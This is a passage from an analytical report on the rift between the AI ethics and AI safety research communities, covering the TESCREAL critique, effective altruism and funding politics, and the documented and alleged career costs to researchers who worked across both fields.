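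Bristow and colleagues did not name the people who commented on their drafts, and they withheld at least seven references, citing the sensitivity of the topic. They did this partly to protect individuals, which suggests they thought a public connection to the dispute could hurt someone. These omissions also prevent readers from checking some of the reported insults.

Political scientists have described how the sorting of opinions reinforces itself, because each group meets fewer people who agree with it on some questions and with its opponents on others. Such people can be "surprising validators", whose support for an argument carries weight because it is unexpected. An ethics researcher who says that some recent progress in AI is real can persuade her colleagues more easily than a safety researcher can. If her colleagues decide that she has joined the safety camp, they have less reason to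 listen because her opinion no longer surprises them.

### The ideology critique

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the charge of a dangerous ideology in First Monday, which also published the Princeton study of the safety community. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements or beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope that people will settle space and become, or create, new kinds of mind. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Rationalists belong to the community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.

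Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system that has a specific use, but that nobody can properly test whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is safe, because developers have not defined what it would be for. They also ask why so many organisations treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they trace the values behind the goal to Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they argue that 20th-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, that the other movements in the TESCREAL bundle are closely tied to it, and that the movements still share many members. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal.

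If Gebru and Torres are right, a researcher who tries to make AGI safe is helping to legitimise a project with discriminatory origins, whatever her motives. That would be a much stronger reason to refuse joint work than the argument that safety research distracts from present harms.

Some of the history linking AI safety to transhumanism is well supported. Campos and Schiff call transhumanism the first major component of the safety field's culture. They report that Bostrom had talked with MIRI's members on mailing lists, partly about transhumanism, for over a decade before he wrote *Superintelligence*. But many safety researchers entered the field after taking a machine-learning degree, and a movement's history can't show what each later member believes.

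In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will transform the future. Republicans and Democrats share assumptions too, such as that citizens should elect their leaders, but nobody concludes that they have the same politics. Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all.

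The label also covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people whom AI could have saved will die if it is delayed. Torres (2023) reported in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen had called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. According to Brennan, Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky on policy than either is to Andreessen.

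In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), only about a quarter of the roughly 250 effective altruists surveyed agreed that effective altruism should focus mainly on longtermist causes. Respondents also rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than work on AI risk, although they expected other members to put AI risk first. Members thus misjudged one another much as outsiders misjudge them. AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, noted that actual funding is closer to what members expected than to what they believe, so the critique may describe the movement's main donors better than its members.

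Brennan goes further and argues that philosophy hardly affects the dispute over AI, because anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone within 30 years has reason to worry about it. This is true only if the probability is high enough. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and nobody needs to care about future generations to make that a priority. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is 8,000, far fewer than road accidents kill every year. Someone who still put extinction first would need another reason, such as the value of the people who would never be born. A researcher's philosophy therefore matters more if she thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

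Bristow and colleagues offer a way to keep the useful parts of the critique. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and a conception, which is one detailed account of what the concept requires. People in both communities can support the concept of keeping AI systems safe. The belief that humanity's destiny depends on AGI belongs to one conception of safety, and a researcher can reject that conception while still working on safety. The argument about testing still holds because it does not depend on who first wanted to build AGI.

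### Effective altruism's name and Washington

Effective altruism also became publicly associated with fraud when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's best-known donors, and Brennan writes that its members universally condemned his fraud. The documented harm to grantees is that his fund did not pay money it had promised. The connection may also have hurt them in other ways, for example if an employer saw the fund's name on a CV and thought of the fraud, but the evidence for this is anecdotal at best.

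A researcher could use archived web pages to count how many of the FTX fund's grantees stopped mentioning effective altruism in describing themselves after FTX collapsed. Comparing them with people who had received similar grants from Open Philanthropy would help separate the effect of the collapse from a general decline in the movement's reputation. If many dropped the name but kept the same research topics and co-authors, the collapse would have changed mainly how they described themselves.

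The movement's name also came to suggest hidden influence. In October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington", and in February 2024 it published another on lobbying. Bristow and colleagues cite both articles when summarising critics' claims that safety organisations placed sympathetic people in influential posts, mishandled conflicts of interest, and steered policy towards the concerns of a narrow group.

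Brennan replies that people in every social movement join governments, raise money and try to persuade influential people. This answers the suggestion of a conspiracy, but not the complaint that one movement has much more money for these purposes than another, or that officials may not know who pays their advisers.

A member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team wrote that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. The examples included export controls on advanced chips, the network of government AI safety institutes and AI companies' safety policies. The staff member was explaining why public argument is not enough and described the results as good, but the account supports the critics' claim that a fairly small group had a real effect on policy.

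Because of this reputation, a reporter or congressional aide may count a boundary researcher as part of the network if Open Philanthropy funds her policy post, even if she only studies how governments buy AI systems.

### Where researchers stand politically

The label TESCREAL has also connected AI safety with the political right. Torres mentions a Washington Spectator article that uses it to explain "Silicon Valley's Rightward Turn". Surveys of researchers suggest otherwise. In 2024, about 55% of some 125 alignment researchers who answered AE Studio's survey called themselves progressive to some extent, as did about 80% of the effective altruists it surveyed. Four alignment researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative.

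AE Studio found nearly all these people through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so they are probably more attached to the community than the average university researcher working on robustness. Among the alignment researchers, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one and most were under 30, which supports the complaint that the safety community is homogeneous, at least in some respects. But they did not all agree on policy, and roughly a third did not support pausing or slowing AI development.

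AI researchers in general also lean left. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 459 researchers and 742 members of the public placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). The shares below combine the answers on each side of the midpoint.

| Position on the scale | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Left (0–4) | 69.5% | 44.3% |
| Midpoint (5) | 14.4% | 18.3% |
| Right (6–10) | 16.1% | 37.3% |

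The researchers and the public differed most on the right, where fewer than 3% of the researchers chose 8, 9 or 10, compared with 19% of the public. On the far left, 13% of the researchers chose 0 or 1, compared with 20% of the public. AI researchers are thus mostly moderate left, and the AI ethics and AI safety communities both recruit heavily from among them.

Neither survey reports results for AI ethics researchers, so the surveys can't be used to compare the two communities. Ethics researchers probably lean left as well, given their subjects and funders. If so, party preference would explain little about why a boundary researcher joined one community rather than the other. Differences within the left could matter more. Bristow and colleagues associate safety research with utilitarian values, which favour the greatest total benefit, and ethics research with prioritarian or egalitarian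 values, which give more weight to people who are worse off.

A city correcting its welfare system could give 100 moderately poor families 6 units of benefit each, a total of 600, or give the 50 poorest families 10 units each, a total of 500. A utilitarian would choose the first option, while a prioritarian who gives benefits to the poorest families one and a half times the weight would value the second at 750 and choose that. Both might vote for the same party, and a survey of left-right affiliation alone would not distinguish them.

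In AE Studio's results, the alignment researchers cared less about compassion and more about liberty than the effective altruists did. This may be why some people on the left regard the safety community as right-wing, though most of its members would disagree.

### Good Ventures and the right

Party politics has affected safety funding more directly in one documented case. Open Philanthropy staff acknowledged in late 2024 that Good Ventures, which paid for most of the grants they recommended, had told them it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. They said the boundaries were fuzzy and might change. They denied that the foundation avoided everything even slightly right of centre, citing its support for the Horizon fellowship, which places fellows in Washington policy jobs where they often work with Republicans.

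The staff also said the limit should make little difference to anyone who wanted to start a conservative group working on catastrophic AI risk. They regularly recommended such groups to other donors, and several million to perhaps tens of millions of dollars was available. In years of searching, though, they had found only a few opportunities they considered good enough.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum were not convinced. One estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the roughly $600 million a year that Open Philanthropy influenced. For that share to be lower, other donors would have had to give more than about $30 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. The staff disputed the estimate, particularly for AI policy, where the critic conceded that other donors might matter more. The critic also argued that the limit would discourage people from founding such groups or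 working more closely with conservatives.

Both sides could be right about the facts they describe. Suppose ten people are each capable of starting a good conservative group on AI risk, but eight take other jobs when they hear that the largest donor will not fund one. Staff who search carefully will find two candidates and have money left over. They will correctly conclude that good groups are scarce, but the donor's limit will have contributed to the scarcity. To find out whether this happened, someone would have to ask people who considered founding a group and decided against it.

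The limit was a form of political selection, but it applied only to advocacy groups. Nothing the staff described would have stopped a Republican from getting a grant to study reward hacking. The limit matters most to boundary researchers who want to move from research into conservative policy work.

Bristow and colleagues thought that the divide between ethics and safety had not yet become entirely partisan. Both the left and the right include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. Bristow and colleagues warned that if the two communities aligned with opposing parties, regulation would deadlock, even on measures that both communities want.

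### Joint campaigns

Researchers from both communities have continued to sign some of the same letters. Bristow and colleagues list campaigns to include general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, to restrict sexual deepfakes made without consent, and to give independent evaluators a legal "safe harbour", which would protect people who test companies' models without permission. Researchers who test a chatbot for racial bias and those who test whether it can be made to help with a cyberattack both need that protection, so they can support the proposal without agreeing on which problem is more important.

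The March 2023 letter was harder to support in this way, because a pause on the largest models put future systems first. That October, FLI and Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, published a joint letter with "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats" in its title, asking for three changes to American policy. The joint letter shows that FLI was willing to combine the two sets of concerns within seven months of the dispute, but one partnership with a campaign group is not evidence that researchers had begun to cooperate.

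In 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers could do so safely. This continued its 2023 argument, but requiring public support would give people outside the industry more of a say, as Gebru and her co-authors had wanted. In March 2026 FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which warns of machines replacing people in ever more roles and of power concentrating in unaccountable institutions. FLI described the declaration's supporters as a broad coalition.

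The language of the 2026 declaration is much closer to the 2023 reply than to the original letter, which emphasized nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace us. But Gebru and her co-authors had complained about FLI's values and donors as well as its choice of topics. New wording alone would not answer those complaints, so it may not win the other side's support.

The Future of Life Institute shows 134,015 names under the 2025 statement, more than four times as many as under the pause letter, but most of these people are presumably not researchers in either field. A more useful comparison would match each letter's signatories to the authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection and measure the share who had published mainly on ethics. A rise in that share since March 2023 would suggest that more ethics researchers were willing to sign a campaign led by a safety organisation. Another useful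 check would be whether signatories went on to write with anyone from the other field.

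## Researchers who worked in both communities and what it cost them

Few researchers have publicly described working between AI ethics and AI safety. Most who did were critics of effective altruism who studied existential risk. They say they lost colleagues and feared for their funding. There is much weaker evidence that any funder refused them a grant, or that any employer ended their job, because their work spanned both fields.

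### Kinds of cost and kinds of evidence

Working in both fields could hurt a researcher in several ways. A funder might turn her down, or an employer might dismiss her, because of what she did in the other field. She might have to write up each result twice, which for the doctoral student with the welfare-ranking system would add 8 to 12 weeks to a paper. People might attack her in public instead of answering her arguments. Critics of effective altruism also describe losing friends, mentors and co-authors, which grant records and publication lists would not show.

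This section calls a cost documented if records show it or the other party confirms it, self-reported if the only source is the person who bore it, and alleged if the source is someone else or the claim is about why another person acted. For example, a researcher knows that her mentor has stopped answering her emails, but she can only allege that he did it to please a donor.

Researchers who criticize a funder would find it especially hard to show that this lost them a grant, because most proposals fail anyway. Suppose a funder accepts 20% of all proposals and ten of its critics apply. If it treats them like everyone else, the chance that all ten are rejected is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it accepts critics at half the usual rate, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Ten rejections would therefore be about three times as likely if the funder discriminated, but they would not be very surprising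 if it did not. A single rejection would be almost no evidence of discrimination.

### Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp

Cremer and Kemp criticised existential-risk studies from inside two of its main institutes. When they released *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) as a preprint on 28 December 2021, Cremer listed her affiliation as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Open Philanthropy had funded the Oxford institute, and its founder, Nick Bostrom, had written the definitions of existential risk that Cremer and Kemp objected to.

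In a revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the field's dominant outlook the "Techno-Utopian Approach". They describe it as a combination of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total wellbeing in the universe. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, and so would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think that few people would accept this, and that a field concerned with all of humanity should not build a minority's values into its central term.

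Those values can decide which risks come first. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million expected lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the same action saves 8. A safety funder's estimate of the value of solving a problem depends heavily on which figure the funder uses.

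Cremer and Kemp suggest separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of which future would be best. They also want the public to deliberate about which risks are worth taking. Otherwise, they argue, the field could recommend responses that do more harm than the risks themselves.

The pair concede that an unrepresentative view can still be right and that not every scholar they discuss holds every part of the approach. Some of the surveys they cite found that the public partly agrees with the experts, depending on how the researchers worded the questions. They do not want the field to close, and they call the academic study of human extinction "commendable and overdue".

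AI ethics researchers also ask whose values count. Cremer applied this question to AI more directly in an interview with Igor Krawczuk, "X-Risk, Governance, Effective Altruism", on the technology podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. The two argued that AI risk is an old problem of politics, power and control with known solutions, and that empirical work should guide ideas about threats.

Cremer described how the paper came about in an essay for Vox, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023). By 2021 she found it "rather exhausting" to disagree with some of effective altruists' core assumptions. She and Kemp hoped their criticism would make room for other approaches. *Doing EA Better*, a post by about ten anonymous members of the movement, quotes what the pair said they lost by writing the paper: "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". The list does not include a grant or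 a job.

The anonymous group also made more serious allegations. It wrote that several senior figures tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending powerful funders, and that the dispute caused conflict at the Cambridge centre for much of 2021. The group named no one and published no letters or emails, so the people it accused cannot easily answer. Its explanation also relies on a claim about their motives.

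The alleged pressure came from colleagues who expected funders to object, not from funders themselves. A foundation that would have tolerated the paper could still have discouraged it in this way without hearing of it. In the 2024 version, Cremer and Kemp do discuss a funder by name, writing that Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy's AI programme, strongly echoes the approach they criticise.

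Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum have disputed parts of this story. One pointed out that readers have only Cremer and Kemp's summary of a long process, most of which took place in private conversations, emails and comments on drafts. Commenters also disagreed about whether Émile Torres had been a co-author at an earlier stage, though the published versions name only Cremer and Kemp. One wrote that threats over a critical paper would be just as bad whoever wrote it, and another replied that if the pair had hidden a co-author, readers should trust their account of the pressure less.

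*Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, March 2023) lists Kemp as a co-author and still places him at the Cambridge centre, 15 months after the preprint. Authors sometimes leave old affiliations in place, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that he did not lose his post because of the preprint.

Cremer and Kemp's critique eventually appeared in the field's own literature. According to the publisher's page, it came out on 3 September 2024 as a 50-page chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, 32 months after the preprint. Academic books are often slow, and nobody has published dates that would link the delay to the dispute.

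The pair also gained an audience through the Vox essay, Cremer's interview on AI risk, and a joint interview, Critiques of EA's *Democratizing Risk and EA with Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp* (2023). In the last of these, they discussed the paper and ways to make the movement's decisions more democratic. Effective altruists read the Vox essay too. When Griffes (2023) posted a link to it under the title *How effective altruists ignored risk*, one reader replied that Cremer had raised "very legitimate concerns" and came across well, apart from "a few potshots". The reader thought it would be a shame if she stopped engaging with the community.

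### The anonymous critics of effective altruism

*Doing EA Better* came from a group of people who mostly worked on existential risk. They did not say whether any of them had worked in AI ethics, but some of their proposals are also common in that field, including more researchers from the humanities and social sciences, more influence for people in poorer countries, and more open decisions about money. They wrote over 20,000 words without pay. Most had insecure jobs that depended on grants, or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They published under the group name ConcernedEAs because they thought they could lose work, invitations and grants if they criticized openly.

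They start by distinguishing shallow criticism from deep criticism. A shallow critic might say that the movement should rate a project 12% higher. A deep critic says that one of the movement's basic methods is wrong, or criticises a prominent member, and often writes like an outsider. In *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract from the longer post, the group wrote that the movement rewards shallow criticism and resists deep criticism.

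They believe that the resistance works through the phrase "value-aligned". They wrote that people use it for someone who accepts a set of views, including longtermism, utilitarianism and a particular way of ranking causes, although it appears to describe anyone who wants to do as much good as possible. A researcher who wants to do good but rejects utilitarianism can therefore be judged not value-aligned. Since grantmakers know one another, word of her views may spread to other funders. If this account is right, labelling leads to selection, because funders choose among people whom others have already labelled.

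Their evidence is mixed. They had seen few deep critiques receive money, and thought that grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions. They had heard of people whose superiors censored them. They also said they had seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work several times because its authors were not value-aligned enough. The last claim is the strongest because they saw it themselves, but they gave no names or dates. Critics may receive few grants because few of them apply, and fear alone could explain why they don't.

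Prominent funders had said that critics should feel free to share their views in applications. ConcernedEAs believed the funders were sincere but did not think it was safe to rely on the promise. If a researcher lives on a $60,000 grant and thinks a critical essay has a 10% chance of losing her the next one, her expected loss is $6,000, and the essay pays nothing. She may keep quiet even if the true chance is zero, and then she won't learn that there was no risk.

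ConcernedEAs wrote on the movement's forum that they would probably remain anonymous until "costly signals" showed that public criticism would not harm a person's career, funding or social life. They suggested offering known critics a year's pay to write at length. They also wanted an independent foundation to investigate the movement, some grants to be awarded by lottery once reviewers had removed the worst proposals, and superiors to stop pressuring employees who wanted to publish criticism.

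Paying five of the critics $100,000 each would cost $500,000, or 0.05% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

ConcernedEAs marked which of their reforms were "strongly inspired by or outright stolen from" a list by Cremer, so she had some influence on other critics. Her influence on funders is harder to see. ConcernedEAs wanted groups to make the movement's funding decisions within five years. Coefficient has since moved away from group decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator.

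In *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, one reader replied to ConcernedEAs by asking for a single high-quality deep critique that had not received a fair hearing. The group's main example was a pseudonymous entry to a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Its author had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, and had feared for their own career. The entry looked far-sighted after FTX collapsed. It had won no prize, but that is different from its author being punished.

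Another reader objected that the group seemed to assume effective altruists rejected anti-capitalist and post-colonial arguments out of closed-mindedness, when the arguments might be bad. A third discussed an essay by a philosopher who had called the movement a case of "moral corruption". This reader doubted that any movement would enthusiastically fund critics who said such things. That is a fair objection to funding every attack, but it is less convincing against funding independent reviews, which other organisations often commission.

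A fourth reader had found people in charities and some parts of academia much more defensive about criticism than effective altruists. If that is typical, some of what Cremer, Kemp and the anonymous group describe happens to people who criticise colleagues in any field. Testing this would require comparing their experience with that of someone in AI ethics who argued that the field should give catastrophic risk more attention. All of these accounts come from people in or near effective altruism, so they cannot show how ethics researchers treat a colleague who takes up safety.

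A pseudonym does not always mean that the writer is afraid of funders. Another pseudonymous critic, whose post was about sexual relationships within the community, told the group that its explanation did not fit their case and that spreading power more widely would not have led them to use their real name. In *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a member argued that if people had good reasons for hiding their names, the movement should fix the environment that made them do it. But the member also thought that some anonymous comments had crossed into "actual cowardice".

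Others have spoken openly. *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles* discusses criticism that people withhold for fear of indirect social consequences. The writer set an example by publicly objecting to inviting companies that develop AI hardware to the movement's career fairs. Objecting to a single policy was probably less risky than attacking the movement's main donors.

A couple of the anonymous authors said they left effective altruism or were pushed out because of their unorthodox views. This is the closest their account comes to reporting a lost job, but they did not say whether they lost paid posts or only their place in the community. Because they are anonymous, nobody can ask their former employers. The best-documented departures in the wider dispute are Gebru's and Mitchell's from Google, where the arguments were about company rules and research on language models, not work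 with safety researchers.

### Atoosa Kasirzadeh

Kasirzadeh's paper with Bálint Gyevnár lists her at two Carnegie Mellon University departments (philosophy, and software and societal systems) and at Google DeepMind in London. She therefore seems to have had a university and a company behind her, whereas Cremer's and Kemp's institutes relied on grants. She and Gyevnár first assembled an open collection of peer-reviewed safety papers, then used it as the basis for half of their comparison of the two literatures.

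Kasirzadeh works in both fields without asking them to merge. She and Gyevnár distinguish three meanings of bridging: connecting the two communities, reconciling their moral and political views, and finding problems that both can work on. They argue only for the third. They write that the first two may be impossible because the communities have different priorities and funding sources. A forced synthesis could also weaken lines of research that are valuable because they are independent.

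They also see some benefits in keeping the fields apart. Researchers who ignore the dispute can protect their institutions' funding from political polarisation and get on with concrete work. Groups that share a conference but avoid their disagreements can still present a united front to regulators. But each field tends to reinvent ideas the other already has, and people can cite the other side's concerns as cover without changing what they do. A researcher who works in both fields can accept this analysis without thinking that colleagues who stay in one are making a mistake.

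Working across the fields took some documented extra work, though not much for a study of that size. The two researchers revised the categories over three rounds, since neither field's list would have been enough. One of them (they do not specify which) then labelled all 3,555 papers twice, first with the categories of each paper's own field and then with the combined list. At one minute per title and abstract, the two passes would take about 118 hours.

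The paper doesn't mention any lost grant, lost job or personal attack, but a researcher wouldn't report one in a comparison of literatures. Kasirzadeh's appointments at least show that a researcher can work on both fields and hold academic posts in two disciplines and a position at a leading AI company. The scarcity of her expertise may be part of the reason, but confirming that would require evidence about how her employers chose her.

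### Deborah Raji, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson

Inioluwa Deborah Raji has written both a confrontational paper about AI safety and a constructive one. She later contributed to the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI. Someone who had read only the confrontational paper would probably not have expected that, and would have been wrong to assign her to one side.

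Contributing let Raji try to influence a document meant for governments, which no one could have done through a FAccT paper or a forum post alone. It is hard to tell how much she changed, because many experts contributed and readers cannot see who wrote which sentence. The document probably benefited too, because a review of AI safety is more credible to sceptics if people who have criticised the field helped to write it.

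The philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson, who had helped lead the White House's science office, crossed the boundary in a different way, by arguing in Science in 2023 for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety. The journal has readers in every discipline, so they could address both communities at once instead of writing a version for each. Few doctoral students can publish there, so the pair's experience is a poor guide to what the student with the welfare-ranking system should expect.

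None of these publications describes a penalty for working in both communities. This is weak evidence that no penalty existed, because academic papers rarely discuss their authors' rejected grants or broken friendships.

### People missing from the record

Researchers who try to work in both fields and give up usually leave no record of the attempt. Suppose a student drops her interviews with claimants because her supervisor says they will not help her get a job in safety, and she publishes only her paper on a misspecified objective. Anyone who later studied her publications would count her as a safety specialist. If she left research before publishing, they would not count her at all.

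These gaps can make the setbacks look smaller than they are. Suppose 100 people set out to work in both fields. As a result, 30 of them suffer serious setbacks, and 20 of those people leave or choose one side. The other 70 suffer only minor setbacks, but 10 of them leave for unrelated reasons. That leaves 70 people, 10 of whom had serious setbacks, so a survey of them would put the share at 14% instead of 30%.

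Attention to conflict has the opposite effect. A journalist looking for a story about silenced researchers would find some of the ten people who suffered heavily and stayed, and would have no reason to interview the other 60. Her readers might conclude that everyone who crosses the boundary suffers. Cremer and Kemp are well known because their paper caused a dispute, and someone who wrote a similar paper without upsetting anybody would be much harder to find.

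The co-authorship data have a similar gap. Roytburg and Miller excluded everyone with only one paper because their network would otherwise have had too few links to analyse. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed 16,126 people, including 1,464 whose single paper used both vocabularies. Some of them had only just started, especially as the collection stops in 2025 and lacks that year's NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. Others may have left research or moved to a company that does not publish.

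| Authors' vocabulary | All authors | With two or more papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 9,634 | 1,233 | 13% |
| Ethics only | 7,264 | 1,003 | 14% |
| Both | 3,792 | 2,328 | 61% |

In these figures, people who work in both fields are more than four times as likely to keep publishing, probably mostly because the keyword count is more likely to class people as mixed the more they publish. A fairer test would classify people by their first paper alone and then see who published again within, say, three years. Roytburg and Miller promised to release their filtered data once their paper was accepted, and those data should make this test possible.

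Claims about scarce expertise have the same problem. The few authors who link the fields in Roytburg and Miller's network look like valuable intermediaries mostly because they have written many papers with many coauthors. A newcomer would not gain that position just by learning both fields.

Unpublished work is harder still to count. One reader of ConcernedEAs' post had written a left-wing critique of the movement but decided not to release it, because they expected people to lump it together with ConcernedEAs' criticism and thought that bad-faith actors were using criticism as a weapon. These reasons did not involve a funder. The decision is on record only because the reader mentioned it in a comment.

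When readers asked for examples of suppressed work, ConcernedEAs replied that there would be few to show if fear stops people from publishing. That is true, but there would also be few if hardly anyone had wanted to write such work. A confidential survey could distinguish these possibilities by asking people what they had decided not to write, what they expected to happen if they did, and whether anyone had warned them. It would have to include people who had left the field, so a good place to start would be a list of everyone who applied for a fellowship or presented at a student workshop in a given year.

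Until someone does this, the known cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

| Person or group | Cost | Type of evidence | Other accounts and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp | Time, friends, collaborators and mentors | Self-reported | Only their own summary of the dispute is public |
| Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp | Pressure from senior colleagues not to publish | Alleged | The accusers are anonymous and name no one; the paper came out as a preprint and a book chapter |
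| Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp | Lost grant or job | None found | Kemp was still listed at his institute 15 months later |
| Anonymous critics of effective altruism | Fear of losing grants and careers | Self-reported | Funders said that critics were welcome to apply |
| Anonymous critics of effective altruism | A couple left or were pushed out | Self-reported | No details of any lost post |
| Pseudonymous contest entrant | Fear for their career | Alleged | Other critics reported it; the entry won no prize, but nobody is known to have punished the author |
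| Reader with an unpublished critique | Work withheld | Self-reported | The reader feared misuse by others, not a funder |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh, with Bálint Gyevnár | Labelling 3,555 papers under two schemes | Documented | She holds posts in two university departments and at an AI company |
| Deborah Raji | None found | Published work only | She contributed to an international safety report |
| Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson | None found | Published work only | They reached both communities through one general journal |
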